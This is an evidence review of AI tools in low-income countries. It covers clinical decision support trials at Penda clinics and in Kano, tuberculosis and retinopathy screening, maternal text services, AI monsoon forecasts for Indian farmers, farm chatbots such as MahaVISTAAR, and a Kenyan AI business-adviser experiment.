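*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial designed to measure patients' health. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and three of the researchers were from Penda and had worked on the first study. The team randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, or being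 harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the comparison group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23 percent of the AI group and 9 percent of the comparison group.

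The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2 percent to 1 percent, or 10 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The estimated reduction was half that, at five fewer per 1,000, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not rule out a smaller, useful one. The researchers note that detecting a modest change in rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

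Even a small effect would justify AI Consult's running cost of 4 cents per patient. If it really prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, each costs $8 to prevent ($40 ÷ 5). Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group. But the 4 cents excludes the cost of the computer system, the staff who maintain it and the training.

An expert panel reviewed a sample of 1,000 red warnings and judged 92 percent safe and appropriate, and about 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. However, the trial found no improvement in antibiotic use for fever or in the care of high blood pressure and child malnutrition.

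Averages can hide rare but important successes. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a murmur in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with helping her catch it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. One such case could matter more than dozens of corrected prescriptions, but one story can't show what she would have done without the tool.

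### When better notes don't mean better decisions

A study in Kano, northern Nigeria, casts doubt on using ratings of clinical notes to measure care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers examined 660 patients at two private clinics. Each worker wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments on it and wrote a revised plan. A doctor then examined each patient independently and treated them. For 491 of the patients, the doctor later rated the worker's two plans without knowing which one was written with AI help.

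The workers found the AI's comments helpful and changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. With AI, workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They didn't detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

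One reason is that the model had only the worker's notes, so its advice couldn't account for symptoms the worker had missed. A reviewer who read the notes wouldn't know about those symptoms either. But giving the model the symptoms the doctor had recorded improved its advice only enough to close a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the doctors'.

The workers were also only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad. The model made nearly four recommendations per patient, and workers followed about a third of them. Recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's as towards it. Leaving the final decision to a person therefore gave patients little protection from bad advice.

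The Kano results don't overturn the first Penda study, because Penda's officers have different training and use a different tool. But that study also relied on ratings of notes, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes (about 600 characters, compared with 490). Some of the apparent fall in errors may be due to better record-keeping.

### Why fewer errors may not make patients healthier

Even when errors fall, patients' health may hardly change. Suppose a tool prevents 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, as the first Penda study implies, and one error in 50 leads to treatment failure within two weeks. The tool would then prevent 1.4 of the roughly 20 failures that normally occur per 1,000 patients. In a group as large as the Penda trial's, it would prevent about seven failures, too few to distinguish from chance.

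Some benefits also appear too late for a short trial to detect. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes over many years, so a 14-day follow-up will miss nearly all of that benefit. Other improvements never reach patients, because they can't afford the recommended medicine or the clinic has run out of it.

Patients' reports can also mislead. In the first Penda study, 7.9 percent of patients who received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 percent of those who received only appropriate ones. Many people presumably expect to leave a clinic with medicine and are satisfied when they do.

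Test scores are an even less direct measure of health. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult, scored about 4.5 out of 5 in Rwanda, significantly better than local clinicians. Its answers cost less than one five-hundredth as much. Real consultations are messier than written questions. Another Rwandan study tested whether models could make referral decisions from live recordings of consultations, but nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete, according to the World Bank.

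### Screening for tuberculosis and eye disease

Screening is an easier task for AI because the software looks for specific signs in a standard type of image. Lower-income countries also have a severe shortage of people to read these images. High-income countries have 104 radiologists per million people and lower-middle-income countries have 14, while all low-income countries combined have fewer than 1,000 radiologists in total.

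Software can score a chest X-ray for how likely it is to show tuberculosis. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended such software as an alternative to a human reader, and several products have since passed its independent tests. The World Bank cites a trial in Malawi that found the software helped patients start treatment. X-ray screening can find people who don't yet have a cough or fever, whom a health worker asking about symptoms would miss.

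Whether the software saves money depends on what it replaces. An Indian government assessment in Maharashtra found that the product qXR was cheaper and more accurate than radiologists at clinics that already took X-rays. At temporary lung-health camps in Nigeria, where health workers brought portable X-ray machines, adding AI-assisted X-rays to questions about symptoms found only eight more cases and raised costs significantly. Developers are also working on phone software that analyses the sound of a cough. This would avoid the cost of the X-ray machine, but the World Health Organization's 2021 recommendation was for chest X-rays.

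Diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye, is a leading cause of preventable blindness. AI software can detect it in a photograph of the retina. In a randomised trial in Bangladesh, clinics with AI screened 39.5 percent more patients per day. In Rwanda, patients were 30.1 percent more likely to follow up on a referral when AI graded their photographs than when they had to wait for a human grader.

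In both countries, the benefit came largely from speed. RP Research Digest's *AI for Health* similarly finds that, more widely, tools that expand access or handle more patients tend to outperform those that only improve accuracy. But faster screening saves patients' sight only if they can then get treatment.

Image recognition can also help target payments. In Kenyan pharmacies, an app reads malaria test results so that a programme can direct its incentives to people who have malaria. The programme increased testing and lowered the cost of treatment per person who tested positive.

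### What happens when 100,000 people are screened

Two numbers describe a screening tool's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. The effect of each depends on prevalence, the share of people who have the disease.

Suppose a health service screens 100,000 adults for tuberculosis in a badly affected area, where 500 of them (0.5 percent) have it. The software gives each person a score, and the service can choose the minimum score for sending someone for a laboratory test. The table compares two hypothetical settings.

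| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 75% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
| True cases flagged | 450 | 375 |
| Cases missed | 50 | 125 |
| False alarms | 19,900 | 4,975 |
| People who need a laboratory test | 20,350 | 5,350 |

Under the lenient setting, about one in 45 people flagged has tuberculosis. A laboratory that can process 100 samples a day would need 204 working days to test everyone flagged, compared with 54 under the strict setting.

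The lenient setting, though more sensitive, can therefore find fewer cases when laboratory tests are limited. If the service can afford only 5,350 tests, the strict setting finds 375 cases. The lenient setting flags 20,350 people, and testing the first 5,350 to arrive would find only about 118 cases.

Screening people at higher risk also helps. If 5 percent of the 100,000 had tuberculosis, perhaps because the service screened only people with a persistent cough, the lenient setting would flag 4,500 true cases and 19,000 false alarms. Nearly one in five people flagged would then have the disease. But screening only people with a cough would miss those without symptoms, whom X-ray screening is especially good at finding.

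### Advice sent to patients

PROMPTS, a service of the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health, sends pregnant women and new mothers text messages that remind them of appointments and explain danger signs. Women can also text questions to a helpdesk, which sorts the questions by urgency and answers them, and they can comment anonymously on their care, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care*. AI4D's *Getting to scale* reports that the service works on a basic phone and has reached nearly 3 million women.

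*Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* describes a randomised trial of PROMPTS in 40 Kenyan health facilities. The service was already operating at scale, with more than 750,000 women enrolled when the study began. An earlier trial had covered only three facilities and fewer than 1,000 women. The larger trial measured what women knew, how well they had prepared for birth, and what care they and their babies received, which can contribute to better health but don't measure it directly.

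The trial also can't show how much the AI contributed, because it compared the whole service with ordinary care. A simple program can send appointment reminders on fixed dates without AI. AI is more useful in the helpdesk, where an urgent message about bleeding could otherwise wait behind hundreds of routine questions. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to compare the full service with one that sent the same reminders but had no AI in its helpdesk.

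*Exploring the implementation of an SMS-based digital health tool* looked at PROMPTS in two of Nairobi's informal settlements, partly by comparing women who had enrolled with women who hadn't. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the women chose whether to enrol.

Chatbots have shown some promise in narrow tasks that don't require diagnosing the user. The World Bank cites evidence from Mexico that a chatbot can improve mental health at low cost by guiding users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. It also cites studies in which chatbots that answered questions about vaccines increased vaccination.

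General medical advice is riskier. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, which discusses a 2026 randomised study of members of the public who used language models as medical assistants, concludes that patients should not yet use public chatbots to diagnose themselves or decide how urgently they need care. Patients may not know which details to give a chatbot, whereas a trained clinician knows what to ask when their account is vague or incomplete. For someone with no clinician within reach, though, the chatbot should be compared with advice from a neighbour or a drug seller, and a study of people with good access to doctors can't show which is better.

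### Why tools fail in new places

A tool that is accurate in the country where it was developed can fail elsewhere. One eye-screening tool, for example, rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because of the lighting in their clinics. At that rate, a programme for 100,000 patients would leave more than 20,000 without a result, and each would need another photograph or a trip to a specialist. Clinics can reduce the problem by darkening the room and retaking poor pictures, and developers can train the software on photographs from ordinary clinics.

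A British model for triage (sorting patients by urgency) lost accuracy when researchers applied it to data from Vietnam. Such a model learns how measurements relate to illness in one group of patients. If patients elsewhere arrive at a later stage of illness, or hospitals use different equipment, the same reading can mean something different. Local researchers can retrain the model on their own hospitals' records or change the score at which it raises an alarm. They then need to test it on patients whose records they did not use for the adjustment.

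The Nigerian tool that recommended too many laboratory tests had a different fault. Its advice might have suited a rich country, where tests are quick and insurance pays for them. For the Kano study, Abaluck and colleagues tried to prevent this by refining the model's instructions through long piloting, but they only partly succeeded, as the extra tests for anaemia and urinary infections show.

Penda adapted GPT-4o without retraining it. The instructions sent with each set of notes describe common diseases in Kenya, the national treatment guidelines and Penda's own procedures. Staff also watched officers at work and stopped the tool from asking for tests that the clinics couldn't perform. Adapting the model this way is much cheaper than building a medical model, but it took many rounds of changes. Some officers still wanted the tool to follow Kenyan guidelines more closely and suggest more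 medicines that are available locally.

### How strong the evidence is

The World Bank describes a March 2026 search that screened more than 280,000 papers and found 9,762 studies of health interventions that used AI. Only 57 tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and health workers in a low-resource setting. Of those, 17 measured the tool's effect on patients' health or on the quantity, quality or cost of care. The Bank therefore reports that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure such effects (17 of 9,762).

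The researchers excluded studies of specialist care and of well-resourced settings before counting the ones that measured effects, so that figure doesn't mean that 99.8 percent of medical AI research ignored results for patients. Of the 57 relevant field studies, 17 (30 percent) measured effects. The bigger shortage is of field studies themselves. Some of the 17 measured only the quality or cost of care, so fewer still can show whether patients became healthier.

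Screening currently has the strongest case for public money, provided the health service can confirm and treat the cases it finds. The World Bank considers language models in frontline care "not yet a priority", which is sensible advice for public clinics that keep paper records. A network like Penda, which already has digital records and managers who follow up on warnings, has more reason to use a 4-cent tool while larger trials continue.

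Other clinics might gain more from simpler software. In 2019 and 2020, before it used language models, Penda added automatic reminders based on fixed rules. These and other efforts to improve quality raised adherence to treatment guidelines from 40 percent to over 90 percent within a year, according to Korom and colleagues. There was no comparison group, but the improvement was very large.

AI may also help patients most through work they don't see, such as managing medical supplies, because better diagnosis can't solve a lack of access to medicines. In Sierra Leone, a machine learning tool that helps manage these supplies increased access to essential medicines by 19 percent, according to the World Bank.

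## Trials with farmers and small businesses

Trials with farmers and shop owners can test fairly directly whether AI raises poor people's incomes, because they measure harvests, sales and profits. But a flood or a power cut can wipe out the gain from good advice, so these trials often show changes in behavior more clearly than changes in income.

### Why farmers want to know when the monsoon will start

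Farmers without irrigation have to time their planting to the rains. If they sow after a false start, when a few wet days give way to a long dry spell, they can lose the crop. If they wait too long, they shorten the growing season. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Indian records that a monsoon three weeks late reduces rice yields by 2 to 3.4 percent and cotton yields by 5.2 to 8.6 percent, even if total rainfall is the same.

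A farmer who knows a month ahead when the monsoon will arrive can decide not only when to sow but also how much land to farm, whether to plant cotton or rice, how much to borrow, and whether to put her money into a shop instead. With a few days' notice, she can only choose when to sow. India's best-known official forecast is little help with the larger decisions because it comes only about two weeks ahead and covers only the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at the country's southern tip. The arrival date there is almost uncorrelated with the date elsewhere in India.

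### A trial in Telangana

In 2022, Burlig and colleagues ran a randomised trial among 1,240 households in 250 villages with little irrigation in the southern state of Telangana. They offered a forecast to farmers in 100 villages and insurance against a late monsoon to farmers in 50 others. The remaining 100 villages were the comparison group.

Fieldworkers delivered the forecast in person in May. It predicted that the monsoon would start between 11 and 19 June, followed by a dry spell until 29 June and then steady rain. The fieldworkers told farmers that the same method had come within a week of the true date in 37 of the past 50 years. The 2022 forecast also proved correct.

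The researchers measured farmers' expectations by asking each one to spread ten beans across a calendar divided into periods of about two weeks, with more beans on the likelier periods. They repeated the exercise after the forecast. Farmers in the comparison group were wrong by about ten days on average. Those who were offered the forecast were wrong by about seven days, a 26 percent smaller error. They had moved their expectations towards the forecast but had not fully adopted it.

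The forecast was for an average year, so it was bad news for farmers who had expected an early monsoon and good news for those who had expected a late one. The table compares each group with farmers in the comparison villages who had similar expectations. An asterisk marks a difference that chance alone would produce less than 10 percent of the time.

| | Expected an early monsoon (bad news) | Expected an average monsoon (no news) | Expected a late monsoon (good news) |
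|---|---|---|---|
| Land farmed | −22%* | −3% | +21%* |
| Spending on seed, fertiliser, labour and other inputs | −9% | −4% | +31%* |
| Harvest by weight | −25%* | −16% | +22% |
| Farm profit | −$401* | −$119 | −$65 |
| Harvest, farmers without flood losses | −22% | −11% | +57%* |
| Farm profit, farmers without flood losses | −$341 | −$96 | +$498 |

Farmers acted on the forecast. Those who got good news were also 17 percentage points more likely to grow a cash crop such as cotton. Those who got bad news seem to have put more effort into businesses off the farm, although this result is uncertain because only 14 percent of households had one.

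The forecast did not raise average farm profit in any of the three groups. Heavy floods in July probably explain part of this, since farmers who had planted more had more to lose. The results look better among the 46 percent of farmers who reported no flood losses, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and even in that group the rise in profit could be due to chance.

The main evidence that farmers became better off is that households offered the forecast spent 7 percent more on food per person, or about 87 cents a month. This result is encouraging but tentative, because the researchers tested five measures of living standards, and testing more outcomes makes it likelier that one will improve by chance. After they adjusted for this, the rise in food spending was no longer statistically significant. An index combining the five measures rose by 0.06 standard deviations. It rose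 most among farmers who got bad news, which is hard to reconcile with the $401 fall in their farm profits.

*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that one season's profit is the wrong test of a forecast. A farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely may buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a normal year. If the dry spell never comes, she earns less than a neighbour who planted the usual seed, but she was still right to protect herself. The paper proposes checking whether farmers who understand a forecast change their decisions. This is a sensible test of usefulness, and it needs a much smaller sample than measuring profit does. But a finance ministry choosing between forecasts and irrigation still needs to know the effect on incomes, which requires trials that run for several seasons.

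### The trial did not test an AI model

The World Bank's 2026 report cites results from Telangana in which some farmers spent up to a third more and others saved up to $560. *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) attributes the savings to AI-powered forecasts.

The spending figure matches the 31 percent in the trial. The $560 does not match any of the main results in the October 2025 paper, which estimates that savings minus debts rose by $184 on average, mostly because farmers owed less. That increase could easily be due to chance.

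The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute in Germany, which used a statistical method to look for early signs of the monsoon in climate data from the preceding months. Burlig and colleagues do not describe the method as AI. A loose definition of predictive AI might include it, but it differs from the neural networks that India has since used. The trial is good evidence that farmers act on an accurate early forecast, whatever method produces it.

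The trial also shows that forecasts have to be delivered to farmers as well as produced. Scientists had published the Potsdam method in 2016, yet six years later fewer than 10 percent of the farmers in the trial were getting weather information from the government or its farm advisers, and most relied on other farmers for it.

### How AI made forecasts cheaper

A conventional weather model needs a supercomputer because it divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and solves the equations of physics for each one. Partly for this reason, some one-day forecasts in low-income countries are worse than seven-day forecasts in rich ones, according to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026).

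An AI weather model instead learns from decades of records how the atmosphere changes over a few hours, often six. To forecast ten days ahead, it takes 40 six-hour steps, each starting from the result of the last. Training is expensive, but a trained model needs far less computing power than a conventional one. Several developers have also released their models openly, so a weather office without a supercomputer can run them.

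The models are also easier to test because they are cheap to run. The monsoon starts once a year, so six years of forecasts give only six tests for any one place. Masiwal and colleagues could rerun most of the AI models on the years from 1965 to 1978, which the developers had not used for training, and compare the results with Indian rain-gauge records.

They tested six AI models and one leading conventional model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead, nearly all the models beat a guess based on the average date in past years. In central India, their errors were typically about two days smaller than the guess's. At 16 to 30 days, most were no better than the guess. The conventional model did about as well as the best AI models, so the advantage of AI on this task was its lower cost.

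### 38 million farmers in 2025

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent weekly AI-based forecasts by text message to 38 million farmers in 13 states. Each message gave the chances that the monsoon would start locally in the coming weeks. The forecasts combined two AI models, one from Google and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with 124 years of rainfall records.

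The history was essential because farmers already know something about the weather. In one region, past records give only a 9 percent chance that the monsoon will start in the week after 26 June, because in most years it has already started by then. A farmer whose fields are still dry on 26 June can rule those years out, which raises the chance for the coming week to 42 percent. A forecast is worth sending only if it beats this updated estimate. Beyond one week, the AI models could not do this alone, but the combined system could for up to four weeks ahead.

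Aitken and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the monsoon started that week and 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. If the monsoon starts in a week with a forecast probability of 70 percent, the score is 0.3², or 0.09. A 40 percent forecast would have scored 0.36. For forecasts one week ahead, the combined system's scores from 2000 to 2024 were about 15 percent better than those of the updated estimate.

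The 2025 season was a hard test because the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. Both AI models had predicted the pause. The combined system scored about 20 percent better than a fixed historical average, although part of that margin reflects how badly the average did in such an odd year. The researchers had designed the system they were judging, but they scored forecasts that had been publicly archived at the time, so they could not have changed them afterwards.

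Many farmers got their forecasts too late. The ministry sent forecasts to 28 areas, each roughly 200 kilometres across. In seven of them, the rains that matter for planting had begun before the first message went out. Aitken and colleagues left these late forecasts out of their evaluation because they couldn't be used to judge the model's quality. The service farmers received was therefore somewhat worse than the accuracy figures suggest.

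The rollout also differed from the Telangana trial in ways that could weaken its effect. In the trial, a fieldworker who worked with a trusted local research institute explained one forecast in person, well over a month before steady rain. In 2025, farmers got a series of text messages that gave the forecast as probabilities and covered at most the next four weeks. The ministry tested the wording with groups of farmers, but a farmer may still ignore a forecast in a text message that she would have believed from a visitor. The rollout's total effect therefore cannot be estimated by multiplying the trial's results by 38 million.

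### A wider rollout in 2026

In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched its own AI-based system, which issues monsoon forecasts every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead. It covers 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of a district) in 15 states and one union territory, according to *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026). Blocks are much smaller than the areas used in 2025, so a forecast can fit a farmer's own fields better if it is still accurate at that scale. The department also began a pilot in Uttar Pradesh that forecasts rainfall for each square kilometre.

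The season again departed from the normal pattern. The department had separately forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala by 26 May, five days earlier than usual, but it came late (Sangomla, 2026, *Monsoon 2026 has arrived*). *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) describes how erratic June rain and weak local advice left small farmers with less time to sow. Millions of farmers still lacked usable local guidance in the year of the launch.

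The approach is spreading beyond India. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation committed $60 million to bring AI forecasts of weather and crop disease to 100 million small farmers over three years (*AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*, 2026). That comes to 60 cents per farmer, though governments will pay some of the delivery costs. If one farmer in 100 gained $60 over the three years, the benefit would equal the foundation's spending, so forecasts can be a good use of public money even if most recipients ignore them.

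### Chatbots that give farming advice

A forecast gives everyone in an area the same information, whereas a chatbot can answer a farmer's own question. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) illustrates the difference by comparing an Indian television programme of the 1980s, which gave the whole country the same generic tips, with an app used by a Kenyan farmer. She asks it about her maize in Kikuyu and sends a photograph of the leaves, and the app confirms that the crop has fall armyworm, a destructive pest.

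A general chatbot might recommend a pesticide that is banned or unavailable in Kenya. To prevent this, developers usually connect the language model to a library of guidance that local agronomists have approved. When a farmer asks a question aloud, the software converts the speech to text, searches the library for the most relevant passages, and instructs the model to answer only from those passages. The software then reads the answer aloud in the farmer's language. Staff can update the advice by replacing a document, without retraining the model.

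Errors can enter at each step. Suppose the software interprets 95 percent of farmers' questions correctly, finds the right passage for 90 percent of those, and summarises 95 percent of those passages faithfully. Only about 81 percent of questions would get a correct answer (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95). Speech recognition is likely to be the weakest step in languages with few recordings to train on. Approved guidance can also be out of date, or too general for a particular soil.

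Farmers have received advice by text message and recorded call for years, so chatbots have to improve on those services. In a 2019 review in the journal *Science*, Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach combined studies of phone-based advice in Sub-Saharan Africa and India. They found that the advice raised yields by about 4 percent and the odds of using recommended inputs, such as fertiliser, by 22 percent. If 20 farmers in 100 would have used an input anyway, about 23 would use it after getting the advice. This effect is small, but text messages cost very little to send.

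Published figures on farm chatbots often measure use rather than harvests. The non-profit Digital Green reported in 2024 that its assistant Farmer.Chat had answered more than 300,000 questions from over 15,000 farmers in four countries, or about 20 questions each. Larger services such as Maharashtra's MahaVISTAAR now have much higher usage figures. To find out what the chatbot adds, researchers would need to give one group of farmers the chatbot and another the same approved guidance by recorded message, then compare their harvests.

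The chatbot's advantage should be greatest for problems that differ from farm to farm, such as pests. For a question with the same answer across a district, such as when to sow, a broadcast message is cheaper and reaches people who would never think to ask. Pethe also points out that farmers who know what is wrong with a crop still need money to treat it.

### A business adviser in Kenya

Small firms face even more varied problems than farms. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. The researchers randomly chose some of them to get an AI business adviser that ran on GPT-4 and took messages on WhatsApp.

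*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the final version published in *Management Science*, reports that the adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But businesses that were already weak did nearly 10 percent worse with it, while strong ones may have done over 15 percent better.

An average effect near zero can hide a widening gap between firms. Suppose 40 strong firms each make $200 a month and 60 weak firms each make $50. If the strong firms gain 15 percent from the adviser and the weak ones lose 10 percent, the average percentage change is zero, but the gap between a strong firm and a weak one grows from $150 to $185 a month.

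| | Each strong firm | Each weak firm | All 100 firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit before | $200 | $50 | $11,000 |
| Monthly profit after | $230 | $45 | $11,900 |
| Change | +15% | −10% | +8% |

The average change in profit across firms is zero (0.4 × 15 − 0.6 × 10), but total profit rises by 8 percent because the firms that gain are the larger ones. An economist who looked only at total profit would call the adviser a success, even though it made 60 of the 100 owners poorer. A strong firm used to make four times as much profit as a weak one and now makes about five times as much.

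To find the cause, the researchers examined the conversations and what owners did afterwards. Strong and weak owners differed in which suggestions they put into practice, but they did not appear to ask different kinds of questions or get different advice.

For example, the adviser might suggest to two café owners that they cut prices, advertise, or open earlier to catch commuters. An owner who knows her costs may see that lower prices would lose her money, and do better by opening earlier instead. An owner who keeps no accounts may cut prices because that is the easiest option, without benefiting from it.

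Like the health workers in Kano, the owners had to judge the AI's suggestions for themselves, and the weaker owners seem to have lacked the judgement to do so. A shop owner may need months to find out that a price cut was a mistake, whereas a customer-support agent usually learns within minutes whether the AI's answer worked.

The separate estimates for strong and weak firms, including the finding that weak firms lost money, are less certain than the average effect because each group contains only part of the sample. The evidence that the adviser affected the two groups differently is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of either effect. The adviser also ran on GPT-4, which is several generations old. A newer model might ask about a firm's costs before recommending anything, but better advice would not necessarily close the gap between the groups if weak firms struggle to choose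 which advice to follow.

A more cautious design would give each owner one or two low-cost suggestions to try for a week and a simple way to check whether profit rose. Another would pair the AI adviser with a human mentor. Each design would need its own trial, and the researchers should report results for weak firms separately.

### Showing start-ups how others use AI

*Mapping AI into Production* reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. It examines what the researchers call the mapping problem, the difficulty of working out where in a business AI would be useful. All the firms received credits to pay for AI models, access to frontier models and technical training, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Half, chosen at random, also saw case studies of companies that had reorganised their work around AI.

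The firms that saw the case studies found 44 percent more uses for AI. Every firm had the same tools, so the difference must come from the examples. This supports surveys in which many firms in developing countries give lack of knowledge as a main reason for not using AI. Case studies are also cheap for a government or business association to provide.

The firms that saw the examples earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others, and the largest gains went to the best performers, according to Infinity Compliance's *Startups that solved AI mapping problem generated 1.9x higher revenue, study finds*. An average like this can depend on very few firms. If 100 firms each earn $10,000 and five then grow to $190,000 while the rest stay the same, average revenue rises to 1.9 times what it was. That is an extreme case, but start-up revenues are often very uneven.

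The start-ups came from many countries and had joined a three-month programme at the business school INSEAD. Their founders could reorganise a product team around AI, but a woman who sells vegetables from a stall has no such team. The best case study for her might be another stallholder who used a chatbot to work out which vegetables made a profit. The experiment does not show whether such examples would help her.

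### Productivity or inclusion

So far, open-ended business advice seems to raise productivity among firms that are already doing well. Forecasts seem more likely to help poorer people, because a farmer needs no special skill to use one and gains most when her expectations are furthest from the truth. In Telangana, the index of living standards did not change for farmers who already expected an average monsoon.

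The farmers in that trial were not the poorest people in their villages. Those in the comparison group farmed 2.1 hectares on average, about twice the average holding in the state. Landless labourers have no planting decisions to make, so a forecast affects them mainly through the work farmers offer. Farmers who got good news from the forecast spent about 35 percent more on labour. If the forecast is for a late monsoon, many farmers may cut back at once, which would protect their money but leave labourers with less work.

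A national rollout could also change prices, an effect that a trial in scattered villages cannot detect. If millions of farmers hear that the season will be good and plant more cotton, its price may fall. Farmers who did not get the message would then receive less for their crop without having been able to adjust.

Charging for forecasts would probably exclude many of the farmers they could help. Burlig and colleagues found that farmers would pay little for a forecast, perhaps because they expected to hear it from a neighbour for free. Yet farmers in the same villages who had not been offered the forecast showed no sign of having learned what it predicted. A government that wants poor farmers to benefit therefore has to send forecasts to each farmer directly, in a form that works on a basic phone.

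## What services already running at scale show

In May 2025 the Indian state of Maharashtra launched MahaVISTAAR, an AI adviser for its roughly 16 million farmers. Officials have since said it has three or four million users. Even a small benefit per farmer would add up at that scale, but operators of such services usually publish how many people they reach and seldom report what happens to them afterwards.

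India has about one public farm adviser for every 5,000 farmers, according to the World Bank, while national guidelines call for one per 400 in hilly areas and one per 750 to 1,100 elsewhere.

### How MahaVISTAAR answers a spoken question

Like a typical farm chatbot, MahaVISTAAR transcribes a spoken question, retrieves approved guidance and reads a short reply aloud. It can also look up current data, as shown in IIIT Bangalore's July 2025 tender document, *RFP Background and Program Overview*, and in the code published by OpenAgriNet, the coalition behind the software.

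Suppose a farmer asks in Marathi whether she should spray her cotton this week. Bhashini, the government's translation platform, translates the transcribed question into English if the next step needs it. A language model then identifies and requests the information needed to answer, in this case cotton guidance from the state's agricultural universities and a local forecast from the India Meteorological Department. For other questions, it can look up market prices, warehouses or machinery for hire.

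The system finds the right guidance by converting each passage and question into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can then match a question about "yellow leaves" to a passage about nitrogen deficiency even if they share no words. The reply also shows where the information came from, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026).

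*OpenAgriNet*, by EkStep's chief operating officer, Jagadish Babu, gives an example of how the system can combine sources. A farmer asks whether her wheat is at risk of disease. The weather office reports 82 percent humidity and four foggy days, a crop monitor supplies the growth stage, and a research database lists the conditions that favour yellow rust, a fungal disease. The system then advises her to inspect the field on the second or third day and spray fungicide only if lesions have appeared. But the weather and crop data describe a whole district, so a farmer in an unusually damp valley gets the same warning as everyone else in the district.

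Giving a market price is safer than recommending a pesticide dose. The price comes straight from a database, so the main danger is that the software misheard the crop or the village. A correct dose also depends on finding the right passage and summarising it accurately. The developers had to catch wrong dosages and misread crop conditions before launch, according to the EkStep Foundation's *100 AI Diffusion Pathways by 2030* (2026).

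### Registered farmers and active ones

Public statements about MahaVISTAAR's reach use different measures. In February 2026, Nilekani said 2.5 million farmers had downloaded the app, according to a transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Population-Scale Digital Public Infrastructure for AI* (2026). The same month, the state's chief minister said it had "reached" 3 million (FinTech BizNews' *30 Lakh Farmers Accessed Maha-Vistaar AI App*). In March, the EkStep Foundation wrote that more than 3 million "now use it". By June, the agriculture minister's figure was 4 million, according to IANS's *Maharashtra's Rs 36,585 Cr Loan Waiver & New Farm Tech* (2026).

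*AI Farmer* (Pawar, 2026) reported that same June that downloads had just passed 1 million, a figure that is probably wrong or out of date. It also gives registrations for six of the state's 36 districts, which add up to about 475,000. If the other districts had registered farmers at the same rate, the state total would be about 2.9 million.

Active use looks much lower. Around March 2026, an app-tracking site estimated that the Android app had 2.8 million installs but only 220,000 monthly active users (AppGoblin's *MahaVISTAAR-AI*). That is 8 percent of installs and 1.4 percent of the state's farmers. The tender's targets were 500,000 farmers a week from July 2025 and active use by 20 percent of all farmers, or 3.2 million.

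The tracker's estimate may be too low. AppGoblin also estimates that 537,000 people installed the app in the preceding four weeks, more than twice its estimate of monthly users. Either many people installed the app without opening it, or the site greatly undercounted use. March also falls outside the main sowing season. The state could resolve this by publishing figures from its own dashboard, which tracks farmers' queries.

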